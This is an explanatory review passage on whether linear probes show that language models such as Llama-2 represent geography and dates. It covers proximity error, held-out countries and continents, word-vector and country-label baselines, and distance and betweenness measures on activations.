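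Linear probes don't always score well. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could recover coordinates from models trained on local descriptions of places, but a nonlinear probe was more accurate. A linear probe that predicted the distance between two places from their activations had an R² of only 0.20. This low score isn't evidence against a map, because a linear probe could fail in this way even if the model stored both positions perfectly. Distance depends on the squared differences in latitude and longitude, which a weighted sum cannot calculate.

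Gurnee and Tegmark also tried probes with far fewer weights. They kept only the largest principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe on ten components has ten weights per coordinate instead of thousands, so it can memorise much less. As they added components, R² rose fairly slowly, but Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, rose much faster. The probe therefore needed fewer components to put places roughly in order than to predict their coordinates accurately. It still needed more than a few, because the first several components mainly separated types of entity.

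The authors take this as further evidence that the model represents space explicitly, since location must account for much of the variation to show up in the top dozen components. But *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the same pattern from a mathematical model of how often words occur together. In that model, positions in space and time appear as waves, the slowest waves fall in the largest components, and a linear probe can recover the positions from a moderate number of components. Location would therefore be expected among the top components if the language model had absorbed these word statistics, whatever it then did with them.

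### Leaving out whole countries

An error of 500 km is serious for a city on the crowded US East Coast and much less so in Siberia. To allow for this, Gurnee and Tegmark use proximity error, the fraction of all predictions that land closer to a place's true position than its own prediction does. Zero is perfect, and random predictions average 0.5.

An invented example with five cities, using longitude alone, shows how it works.

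| City | True longitude | Predicted longitude | Error in degrees | Predictions that land closer | Proximity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 5 | 3 | None | 0 |
| Berlin | 13 | 20 | 7 | Warsaw's | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Warsaw | 21 | 19 | 2 | Berlin's | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Minsk | 28 | 26 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Moscow | 38 | 33 | 5 | None | 0 |

The average proximity error is 0.08. Moscow's prediction is 5 degrees off but adds nothing to the error, because no other prediction lands nearer to Moscow. Warsaw's prediction is only 2 degrees off, but it adds to the error because Berlin's prediction lands closer to Warsaw. In a test set of 7,900 places, a proximity error of 0.071 means that, for a typical place, about 560 other predictions land closer than its own.

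The researchers used this measure to test whether the activations contain only country labels. A random split can't detect this, because the probe learns where each country is from the training set. So they removed every place in one country, fitted the probe on the rest of the world, and used it to locate the missing places. They repeated this for each country and ran the equivalent test on the other lists.

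Suppose the activation for "Lyon" contained only a label for France, unrelated to the labels for other countries. If the training set included no French places, the probe would have no examples from which to learn a weight for that label. The ridge penalty would keep the weight at zero, and the probe would place every French town at roughly the average position of the training places.

The table gives the results for the 70B model. The last two columns show the results when a type of entity was left out instead of a region or period.

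| List | Region or period left out | Error with it in training | Error with it left out | Error with entity type in training | Error with entity type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
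| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For countries, the error more than doubles but stays well below 0.5, so unrelated country labels cannot be the whole explanation. In plots of the predictions, the missing countries tended to appear in the right direction but not the right place. The paper concludes that the activations preserve relative position, and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees.

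They call this weak evidence, which seems right because a model might have a hierarchy of labels, with one for western Europe as well as one for France. The probe could then learn the position of western Europe from Germany and Spain and put French towns there too, in roughly the right direction but not quite the right place. A more informative test would be whether a probe trained without any French places still puts Lille north of Marseille. The average error doesn't measure this, because it combines mistakes within a country with a shift of the whole country.

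Probes trained on four of New York City's boroughs came close to failing altogether on the fifth, with an error of 0.433 for the 70B model and 0.473 for the 7B model.

Leaving out a century hardly affected the predictions for historical figures. This is not strong evidence for a timeline, because the test is easier than the one for countries. All but two of the thirty centuries have others on both sides, so the probe usually has to fill a gap between dates it has seen. The average is therefore little evidence of whether the probe could extrapolate to earlier or later dates. Feuerstein and colleagues tested this with commercial embedding models and daily averages of news articles from May 2020 to October 2025. An axis drawn between two dates ordered the days between them well but was unreliable for earlier and later days. They conclude that the axis reflected gradual changes in news topics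 during that period rather than a general direction for time.

Testing across entity types checks whether a model stores coordinates along the same directions for every type. A model could store the latitudes of cities along one direction and those of lakes along another, which would make it harder for the model to compare a city with a lake than to compare two cities. A probe fitted on both types could add the two directions together and so fail to reveal that they are separate, but a probe fitted without lakes should fail on them. On the three lists of places, the error rose only modestly when a type was left out, which suggests that the types largely share directions. But the authors never left out the largest type on a list, such as cities and other populated places on the world list, so the probe always had most of its usual examples.

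Songs, films and books were the main exception, with the error rising from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order was still good, and the paper suggests that the dates were shifted as a group because the types are not spread evenly over the years. Such a shift would preserve the order of two books but could reverse the order of a book and a film.

### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model's own format is a hierarchical mesh rather than a pair of coordinates or a set of labels. In such a mesh, the model has reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted mixture of the nearest ones. At a coarse scale, Lyon might be mostly "western Europe". At a finer scale, it might be half Paris and half Marseille. Paris is at roughly 49 north and 2 east, and Marseille at 43 north and 5 east, so an equal mixture gives 46 north and 3.5 east. Lyon is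 actually at 45.8 north and 4.8 east. A linear probe that is right about Paris and Marseille would also give 46 north and 3.5 east, because its estimate for a mixture of two activations is the same mixture of their coordinates.

The conjecture would explain why the results fall between the hypotheses. If the mesh has only one point per country and the model represents each place by the nearest point alone, the mesh amounts to a set of country labels. With many points and graded mixtures of them, it would be hard to distinguish from stored coordinates. The authors expect larger models to have more points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities, but they haven't tested this. They suggest searching for the reference points directly and examining a model at different stages of training to see whether separate labels gradually form a single layout.

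The 2023 abstract of "Language Models Represent Space and Time" said that language models learn "literal world models". The 2024 revision softened this to say that they possess "basic ingredients of a world model". The later wording fits the probe results better, since these concern the position of one name at a time. Apart from some experiments on individual neurons, the study does not test whether the model uses those positions. The authors "conjecture, but do not show" that a broader causal model builds on them.

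### Which results hold up in other models

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and much more capable models have since replaced it, but probes can recover coordinates at world scale from other models too. Godey and colleagues used the world list to fit linear probes to GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, BERT and several other families. They recovered some geographical information even from very small models, and R² rose with size in every family. Size is not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did about as well as a Pythia model three times its size.

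Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out as the reason for larger models' higher scores by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and found that scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because a linear probe can't compute anything from two copies that it couldn't compute from one. The duplication does little except weaken the ridge penalty. Comparing models on the same number of principal components would be a better test.

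They also found that the gains from size were uneven. Larger models had lower errors on every continent, but their errors varied more between countries, relative to the average. Errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of Pythia's training text, and had no clear relation to a place's population. This unevenness may help explain why, in Gurnee and Tegmark's results, R² on the world list rose from 0.881 to 0.911 between the 7B and 70B models, while the average proximity error in the country test stayed at 0.071. That average is taken country by country, whereas R² depends most on the countries with many places on the list.

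Feuerstein and colleagues' study of commercial embedding models provides a useful check on memorisation, because their method involves almost no fitting. For Google's text-embedding-004, they defined each geographical axis using just two pairs of example places. Positions along the axes had a correlation of 0.796 with latitude and 0.941 with longitude, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Some places were badly misplaced, including the Statue of Liberty, possibly because it has replicas around the world and its name is made of common words.

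Feuerstein and colleagues also point out that an ordinary probe treats places at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west as 358 degrees apart, although they are neighbours. They drew a separate axis for the cities between Tokyo and Manhattan, going east across the Pacific. The order of the cities along this axis had a Kendall correlation of 0.848 with their true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. But there are few large cities in the middle of the Pacific, so part of the correlation may come from separating East Asia and Australia from the Americas.

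Newer models have not yet produced better evidence at the scale of a city. Chu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on locations within Los Angeles and London. Before they gave the models any geographical training, their nonlinear probes had larger errors than afterwards. Groups of similar activations were scattered almost at random when plotted on a map of the city. They used descriptions from property listings instead of place names, so this doesn't directly repeat the New York City test. None of these later studies repeats the full original procedure, with linear probes on named places, in a general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026.

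A probe's score needs a baseline, even if a rerun reproduces it exactly. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections with an R² of 0.988. On a network of the same design with random weights, the probe still reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The untrained network had learned nothing about Manhattan, so that part of the score must come from regularities in its input that the probe could use. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reran the New York City probe on Llama-2-7B and got 0.218, almost exactly the published 0.219, but a predictor that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.33.

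## Comparing the probe with word statistics and group labels

Word associations, like spelling, can raise a probe's score. Writers mention Lyon alongside Paris and the Rhône, and Osaka alongside Tokyo and the yen. If such associations are enough to place a city roughly, a good score doesn't show that a language model has learned any geography beyond which words occur together. Researchers can check this by running the same probe on static word vectors for the same names instead of the model's activations. They can also predict each place's position from its country alone, or each person's year of death from the century alone.

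A static word vector records only which words occur near a given word, and the researcher averages the vectors for a name of several words. If the vector for "Fenway" is (1, 4, 0) and the vector for "park" is (3, 0, 2), then the vector for "Fenway Park" is (2, 2, 1). The vector for "park" is the same here as in "Hyde Park" or "park the car", because no later step adjusts it to the context. Because this method captures word associations crudely, Barenholtz treats its score as a lower bound that richer associations could only raise.

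### Cities in newspapers and in Middle-earth

Researchers were finding geography in text statistics before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities' names were in three newspapers. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. Unlike a probe, this procedure isn't fitted to real coordinates, so fitting could not have produced the layout. The layout's correlation with the real one ranged from 0.28 for the New York Times to 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.56 for the averaged guesses of 28 students in Memphis. The procedure doesn't determine compass directions, so the researchers had to match its axes to north-south and east-west afterwards.

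Louwerse and Zwaan also raised an early version of the worry about group labels. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might seem similar only because both appear next to "Tennessee". To check, they counted how often the city names themselves occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text. The correlation was 0.32, within the range they had found with the newspapers.

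In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) predicted the positions of cities in the fictional Middle-earth from how often their names occurred together in Tolkien's books. People who had read the texts and people who had memorised a map placed the cities in very similar positions. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones later controlled word co-occurrence experimentally and found that traditional word-vector models needed the names to occur together directly to reconstruct a map.

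Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, came closer to a modern probe. They used 124 cities to fit a linear formula that converts word vectors to points on a globe, then tested it on 316 others. The best vectors gave a mean error of 1,437 km, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement. They also checked whether cities kept their correct neighbours, because the same average error can come from shifting a whole region, which keeps neighbours together, or from scattering its cities, which separates them. With the best vectors, about four of a city's ten nearest neighbours were correct. The worst errors were for cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe, whose name is also that of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

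In 2021, Liétard and colleagues compared static word vectors with language models by running probes on 3,527 cities. They measured how much lower each probe's error was than that of a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates. With a nonlinear probe, the error was 67 per cent lower for Word2Vec vectors, a larger reduction than for any of the language models. With a linear probe, the larger version of BERT did slightly better than Word2Vec, at 56 per cent against 50. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 km, so the probes could often place a city on the right continent, but not much more precisely than that.

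Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the earlier studies of word statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show how well word vectors would do on the much longer lists used for the Llama-2 results.

### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz filled this gap for the lists of world places and historical figures. He used the original training and test split and the same kind of linear probe, and his run on Llama-2-7B came within about 0.01 of the published scores. Probes on averaged word vectors from three standard collections (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. So the associations of the words in a name, without any processing of context, account for about half of the variance.

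His analysis of individual words suggests how this is possible. Names of places farther east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places are closer to "dengue". The similarity of a single word to the place names correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, and a probe can combine many such similarities.

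Llama-2-7B was still far ahead, with an R² of 0.88 for both latitude and longitude. Its activations have 4,096 entries, compared with 300 for the word vectors, which might have given its probe an unfair advantage. But when Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 principal components, the scores fell only to 0.86 and 0.87. He also tested the vectors Llama-2 starts with, before any layer has changed them, averaged over all the tokens of a name. These reached only 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as ordinary word vectors, so most of the gain comes from what the layers do with a name.

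The layers may work out which place a name refers to. An averaged vector for "Springfield" mixes every Springfield with anything else of that name. To avoid this mixing, Barenholtz used entity vectors, which are static vectors that each represent a Wikipedia article instead of a word. Each entity vector is trained to predict the other articles connected to its article and the words around links to that article. Entity vectors exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the historical figures. The table compares all the methods on those names, which are easier than the rest for every method.

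| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Word vectors trained with the entity vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
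| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On dates, the entity vectors scored higher than Pythia and close enough to Llama-2 that the difference could be chance. On places, their R² matched Pythia's and was about 0.11 lower than Llama-2's.

The entity vectors compare much less favourably on median error for places, which is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. Two methods can have the same R² but such different medians because R² depends on squared errors, so one error of 150 degrees counts as much as a hundred errors of 15 degrees. Pythia must place most names fairly accurately and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors place nearly all of them moderately badly. An R² of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that static vectors reproduce Pythia's layout.

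Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favors the entity vectors. Each vector is already tied to the right referent, whereas a language model has to infer the referent from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. He calls the result an existence proof that, once the referent is known, fixed associations with other words and articles are enough to achieve most of the probe's performance.

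### How a country label can score 0.96

The country-mean predictor assigns each test place the average position of the training places in its true country. Barenholtz found that its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any language model. The equivalent predictor for centuries scores 1.00 after rounding.

An example with nine towns shows how this can happen. The table gives their longitudes in rounded degrees, with west as negative, and the guesses of two invented predictors. For simplicity, the country-mean predictor here uses the averages of these same towns. The shifted predictor gets the spacing within each country exactly right but places every country 30 degrees from its true position.

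| Town | True longitude | Country-mean predictor | Shifted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brest | −4 | 2 | 26 |
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Strasbourg | 8 | 2 | 38 |
| Fukuoka | 130 | 135 | 100 |
| Kobe | 135 | 135 | 105 |
| Tokyo | 140 | 135 | 110 |
| Tijuana | −117 | −101 | −87 |
| Mexico City | −99 | −101 | −69 |
| Cancún | −87 | −101 | −57 |

The average longitude of all nine is 12, and the squared errors from always guessing 12 add up to 84,572. The squared errors of the two predictors give

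country-mean: 1 − 578/84,572 = 0.99
shifted: 1 − 8,100/84,572 = 0.90

The country-mean predictor scores much higher, although it puts Tijuana and Cancún, which are more than 3,000 km apart, at the same longitude. This error barely lowers R² because the distances between France, Japan and Mexico are much larger than the distances within them. In the real list, too, about 96 per cent of the variation in position is between countries.

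Barenholtz therefore adds a score for order within a group. He subtracts each country's average from the true positions and from the predictions, then correlates what remains. In the example, Brest, Paris and Strasbourg become −6, 0 and 6, and so do the shifted predictor's guesses for them. Its guesses also match exactly in Japan and Mexico, so its correlation is 1. The country-mean predictor's guesses all become 0, and it scores 0.

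This score is more relevant to the dispute about maps. Knowing where countries are is enough to tell that Paris is west of Tokyo, but not that Brest is west of Strasbourg, because both are in France. People make mistakes when they rely on such groups. Louwerse and Zwaan describe a 1978 experiment by Stevens and Coupe in which participants failed to recognize that Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California, since most of Nevada lies east of California. A model whose activations contained only state labels would make the same mistake, but a model with usable positions for the two cities could avoid it.

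| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century alone | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

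Llama-2 does best within countries, but its scores are low. If the positions and predictions followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that the probe correctly picks the more northerly of two places in the same country about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For two people who died in the same century, a correlation of 0.12 would mean that it correctly picks the later death about 54 per cent of the time. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removes all predicted differences within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences that the probe predicted between places in the same country therefore made its predictions less accurate overall.

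Llama-2 seems much better on order within a continent, a possible compromise between the two scores, with a correlation of 0.80 for latitude. The country-mean predictor reaches 0.92 on the same measure, so most of the apparent order within Europe or Asia could come from sorting places into countries.

These results fit the group-label hypothesis, but they would also fit an imprecise map. Half of Llama-2's predictions miss by more than about 750 km, and France is only about 1,000 km from north to south. With errors of that size, a probe would often put French towns in the wrong order even if the activations encoded graded positions and no labels. The test is even harder for dates, because two people who died in the same century died at most 99 years apart, and Llama-2's median error on the full list is 95 years. The correlation of 0.12 therefore shows that the recovered timeline is coarse,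 but not that the activations sort people into centuries.

### What is left without the country

Subtracting a country's average activations from those of each place in it can distinguish a blurred map from a set of country labels. Suppose the activations for French places average (3, 1), and those for Lille and Marseille are (4, 1) and (2, 1). Subtracting the average leaves (1, 0) for Lille and (−1, 0) for Marseille. If the activations contained only a label for France, both remainders would be (0, 0), and no probe could tell the two cities apart.

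Barenholtz did roughly this for every country. He fitted a linear formula that predicts the activations from the country label, subtracted its predictions, and trained a new probe on the remainders. R² necessarily fell to 0.01 or less because the remainders no longer show which country a place is in. But the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. The correlation within centuries stayed low, at 0.13 for Llama-2.

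The correlation probably rose because the new probe can learn only from differences within countries. An ordinary probe minimises its total squared error, nearly all of which comes from differences between countries, so its weights separate countries well even if they order places within each country poorly. The new probe recovered much more of that order, so the 0.35 in the table above understates how much the activations contain. With a correlation of 0.55, a probe would correctly identify the more northerly of two places about 69 per cent of the time, on the same assumption as before.

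This is the study's best evidence that the probe reads more than a country label. The new probe also uses the same weights for every country, so the same direction in the activations must, to some extent, correspond to north in many of them.

Finer labels could still produce part of the result. If the activations contained a label for each US state, a probe could learn that Texas is in the south and Minnesota in the north, and so order American places even if the activations did not encode position on a continuous scale. Many places on the world list came with state or province names, which could supply such labels. The correlation also pools all countries, and places in large countries affect it most because they lie farther from their country's average. An overall figure of 0.55 could therefore reflect good ordering in the United States and Russia and almost none in Belgium.

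Barenholtz next tested how much of this remaining order static word vectors could explain. He removed from Llama-2's remainders everything that the word vectors could predict linearly, and the correlations fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size barely changed them. A linear formula therefore cannot recover most of the order within countries from averaged word vectors, though the richer entity vectors might explain more of it. For historical figures, the same step reduced the correlation from 0.13 to 0.03.

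So the case for something finer than labels is considerably stronger for places than for dates.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz also tested whether a probe could locate places on a continent missing from its training set. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. This seems to conflict with an earlier test by Gurnee and Tegmark, in which probes did fairly well on missing countries. In that test, the same model's average proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.170, still much better than the 0.5 that random predictions get.

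Part of the conflict comes from the baseline for R². A score of zero means the probe did only as well as guessing the average position of all the places, including those on the missing continent, which the probe wasn't trained on. In the nine-town example, one country can be left out at a time, with a probe that always predicts the average of the six towns it was trained on. That probe puts the Mexican towns at 68.5 degrees east, the Japanese towns at 49.5 west and the French towns at 17 east, and its R² over all nine is −1.24. Because a probe that has learned nothing scores below zero in this kind of test, a negative R² alone doesn't show that a probe has done worse than one that has learned nothing.

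Proximity error also gives less weight to large misses. A miss of 10,000 km adds at most 1 to the total before averaging, but R² uses squared errors, so a miss that large can dominate it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but the wrong place, an error that lowers R² sharply.

Even with allowances for the scores, the continent test showed a real failure. When the Americas were missing, Llama-2's median longitude error was 152 degrees. If the error is eastward, a town at 90 degrees west would be placed near 62 degrees east, in Central Asia. Latitude errors were smaller in some cases, with a median of 6.5 degrees for Asia.

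The tests differ most in whether the probe has to extrapolate. A probe can still place French towns if its training data leaves out France, because they resemble places in neighbouring countries. It has to extrapolate if the data leaves out the Americas, because it then has almost no examples from the wide band of longitudes between the Azores and Polynesia. The results are compatible if the activations mainly show how closely a place resembles others in familiar regions.

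That need not mean the model has no map, because a linear probe can fail at extrapolation even when the stored positions are perfect. Imagine a model that stores places on the equator by their position on a circle seen from above the North Pole. Let x be 1 at longitude 0, 0 at 90 degrees east and −1 at 180 degrees. For places in the eastern hemisphere, the formula

longitude = 90 − 90x

is exactly right at those three points and never off by more than 19 degrees in between. A place at 90 degrees west also has x = 0. A probe using this formula would put it at 90 degrees east, on the opposite side of the world. The model's map would be flawless, and the error would come entirely from reading a circle as a straight line. The failure on missing continents is therefore evidence against a single straight direction for longitude that runs all the way round the globe, and only weak evidence against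 a map.

For dates, Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left each out of the training set in turn. Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe had −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the entity vectors −0.27. The entity vectors had almost equalled Llama-2 when every period was in the training set, so their accuracy depended on having seen people from the same period. Llama-2's activations carry over somewhat better to periods left out of training, but its median error was still 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, which both require extrapolation. Its median error was 97 to 133 years for the three periods in between, which have training examples on both sides.

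### Barenholtz's own reading

Barenholtz's doubts about decoding apply even to probes that work on new names, because probes on static vectors also work on new names. Llama-2's advantage over static vectors might come from a more sophisticated record of the same associations or from something of a different kind, and he says that his comparisons cannot fully separate the two. The comparisons also don't show whether a model uses what a probe can read. Averaged word vectors and activations differ in training text, training objective and architecture, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to any one of these.

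The largest model in the study is Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz notes that much larger models may encode more than coarse groupings or give better results when continents are left out, and he recommends running the same controls on them. He also proposes testing names whose real location or date conflicts with what the words suggest. For example, a probe that relies on word associations should place Paris, Texas, too close to France, and future studies could measure the size of this shift for hundreds of such names.

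## Measuring distance and betweenness among the activations

Barenholtz's controls suggest that, at least for places, a probe can read more than a country label from a language model's activations. This leaves open whether the activations are arranged like the places themselves. For example, Berlin's activation might lie between those of Paris and Warsaw, and places that are far apart might have activations that are far apart. The answer depends on how we measure the distance between two activations, and there are three reasonable ways to do it.

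### Three distances

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations for 1900, 1950 and 2000 were (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other years lie on the half circle that joins these points. A probe that multiplies the first number by 50 and adds 1950 gets all three years right. The table gives the distances between these three years, leaving out the factor of 50.

| How distance is measured | 1900 to 1950 | 1950 to 2000 | 1900 to 2000 |
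|---|---|---|---|
| On the probe's line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight through the full space | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Along the curve | 1.57 | 1.57 | 3.14 |

The probe uses only the first number, so it flattens the half circle onto a line. The full-space distance uses every number and is the length of the straight line between two points. The distance along the curve is measured around the half circle, through only the points that correspond to years. For places, the probe flattens a sheet onto a plane instead of a curve onto a line.

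On the probe's line and along the curve, the two shorter distances add up to the longest one, so 1950 lies exactly between the other two years. In the full space, the shorter distances add up to 2.83 and the longest is 2, so 1950 is not on the straight line between the other two years.

Distances on an accurate probe's line or plane are bound to match real ones, so only the other two measurements can add evidence. But a mismatch in the full space is weak evidence against a map, because a later layer could take the same weighted sum as the probe and use the flattened positions.

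### Flat coordinates on a round Earth

Feuerstein and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe gives wrong distances across the 180-degree line of longitude. Suva, the capital of Fiji (18.1 degrees south, 178.4 east), and Apia, the capital of Samoa (13.8 south, 171.8 west), are about 1,150 km apart, but their longitudes differ by about 350 degrees when west is negative. Averaging their coordinates gives a point in the South Atlantic.

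Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, dealt with this by changing how they measured a probe's errors during fitting. They worked with DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than two billion parameters. Instead of squared errors in degrees, they used the haversine formula for distance on a sphere:

h = sin²(latitude difference / 2) + cos(latitude 1) × cos(latitude 2) × sin²(longitude difference / 2)
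distance = 2 × Earth's radius × arcsin(√h)

The formula gives the same result for a longitude difference of 350 degrees as for one of 10 degrees, so the distance between Suva and Apia comes out short. It also accounts for degrees of longitude shrinking towards the poles.

When the probe for GPT-Neo was fitted using squared errors in degrees, its predictions formed shapeless blobs, and Chinese and Japanese cities overlapped. With the spherical formula, most cities in China, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom fell within their own countries. The activations were the same in both cases, and the better fitting method recovered more from them. Because the spherical geometry comes from the formula, Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model encodes the geometry of the Earth as well as the values of latitude and longitude.

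Another remedy is to give each place three coordinates instead of two, measured from the centre of the Earth in units of its radius:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)
y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)
z = sin(latitude)

On a sphere of radius 1, Suva is at (x, y, z) = (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Apia is at (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24). The straight line between them is 0.18 of the Earth's radius, or about 1,150 km. A linear probe can predict x, y and z as easily as it predicts latitude and longitude, and these coordinates don't jump at the 180° meridian as longitude does.

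### A score for betweenness

A test of betweenness needs a score that works for any of the three distances. Dividing the direct distance from A to C by the distance through B gives such a score, with 1 as perfect, but any place very close to A or C scores high, even if it lies beyond that end. On the route from Paris to Warsaw, Berlin scores 1,367/(877 + 517) = 0.98. Versailles, which is 17 km from Paris on the side away from Warsaw, also scores 1,367/(17 + 1,384) = 0.98.

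The angle at B is a better guide. If AB, BC and AC are the three distances, the following score is minus the cosine of that angle:

score = (AC² − AB² − BC²) / (2 × AB × BC)

It is 1 if B lies exactly between A and C, 0 if the lines from B to A and C meet at a right angle, and −1 if B lies on the same line but beyond one end. The scores for the two cities are

Berlin: (1,367² − 877² − 517²) / (2 × 877 × 517) = 0.92
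Versailles: (1,367² − 17² − 1,384²) / (2 × 17 × 1,384) = −1.00

(The formula assumes a flat triangle, which is accurate enough within Europe.)

If all three points are equally far apart, the score is −0.5. Every triple of the row-number activations described earlier would get this score. A useful baseline is therefore −0.5, so a score of 0 in the full space already indicates some order.

The score is sensitive to errors in the probe. If a probe placed Paris and Warsaw correctly but put Berlin 750 km farther from the line between them, which is about Llama-2-7B's median error, Berlin's score would fall from 0.92 to about −0.27. If the probe shifted all three cities by the same distance in the same direction, the score wouldn't change. A probe with errors of this size can test betweenness for Lisbon, Cairo and Delhi, which are far apart, but a test on three European capitals depends on whether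 neighbouring places share the same errors.

### Comparing two tables of distances

Researchers usually compare distances in the full space with representational similarity analysis. They put the real distances between every pair of items in one table and the distances between their activations in another, then calculate how well the two tables agree. Because the method uses only distances, it can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used it to compare language models with people's choices of which of three words was the odd one out.

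A common version gives a single result for the whole table. For example, *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) calculated the distances between 180 concepts, once in a model and once in a brain region, then correlated the ranks of the two sets of distances. Each pair of concepts appears twice in a table, so the calculation used only the lower half.

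Chen and colleagues instead calculated one correlation for each country. They ran city names through the models, averaged the activations and coordinates of each country's cities, and measured the distances between countries. For each country, they checked whether the countries nearest to it geographically also had the nearest activations.

Of Germany, Poland and Japan, Germany is the closest to France and Japan is the farthest. If their order by activation distance from France is Germany, Japan, Poland, the two orders agree on two pairs (Germany–Poland and Germany–Japan) and disagree on one (Poland–Japan). Kendall's rank correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

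The average correlation across countries was 0.202, 0.207 or 0.213, depending on how the researchers measured the distance between activations. A correlation of 0.2 means that the two orders agree on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only 5 of 20 countries had statistically significant correlations. In the paper's introduction, Chen and colleagues claim a high correlation for distances between cities, but these results are for countries, and they call them "not highly robust or conclusive".

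It isn't clear how many countries each correlation was based on, because the paper gives averages for 100 countries and significance tests for 20. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a correlation had to exceed about 0.33 if each country was compared with 19 others, but only about 0.13 if it was compared with 99. So the small number of significant results may only mean that the test included too few countries.

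How the researchers averaged the activations may also have weakened the result. They included all the tokens in a prompt about a city's latitude and longitude, even the words that were the same for every city. The length of a city's name could therefore have affected the average for that city.

But there is a more general reason to expect a low correlation. Activations also record what kind of place a name refers to, how famous it is and what language the name comes from, and the full-space distance includes all of this. Suppose the activations for Paris and a nearby village differ by 1 in the directions that encode position and by 30 in the others. Those for Paris and Berlin, which are both famous capitals, differ by 11 in position and by 10 in the others. The full-space distances are

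Paris to the village: √(1² + 30²) = 30.0
Paris to Berlin: √(11² + 10²) = 14.9

The activations for Berlin are much closer to those for Paris than the village's are, even though the stored positions are perfect and a probe could read them. The same unrelated differences push betweenness scores towards −0.5. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore compatible with excellent stored positions, but also with labels for continents, because neighbouring countries would share a label.

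### Why months form a circle

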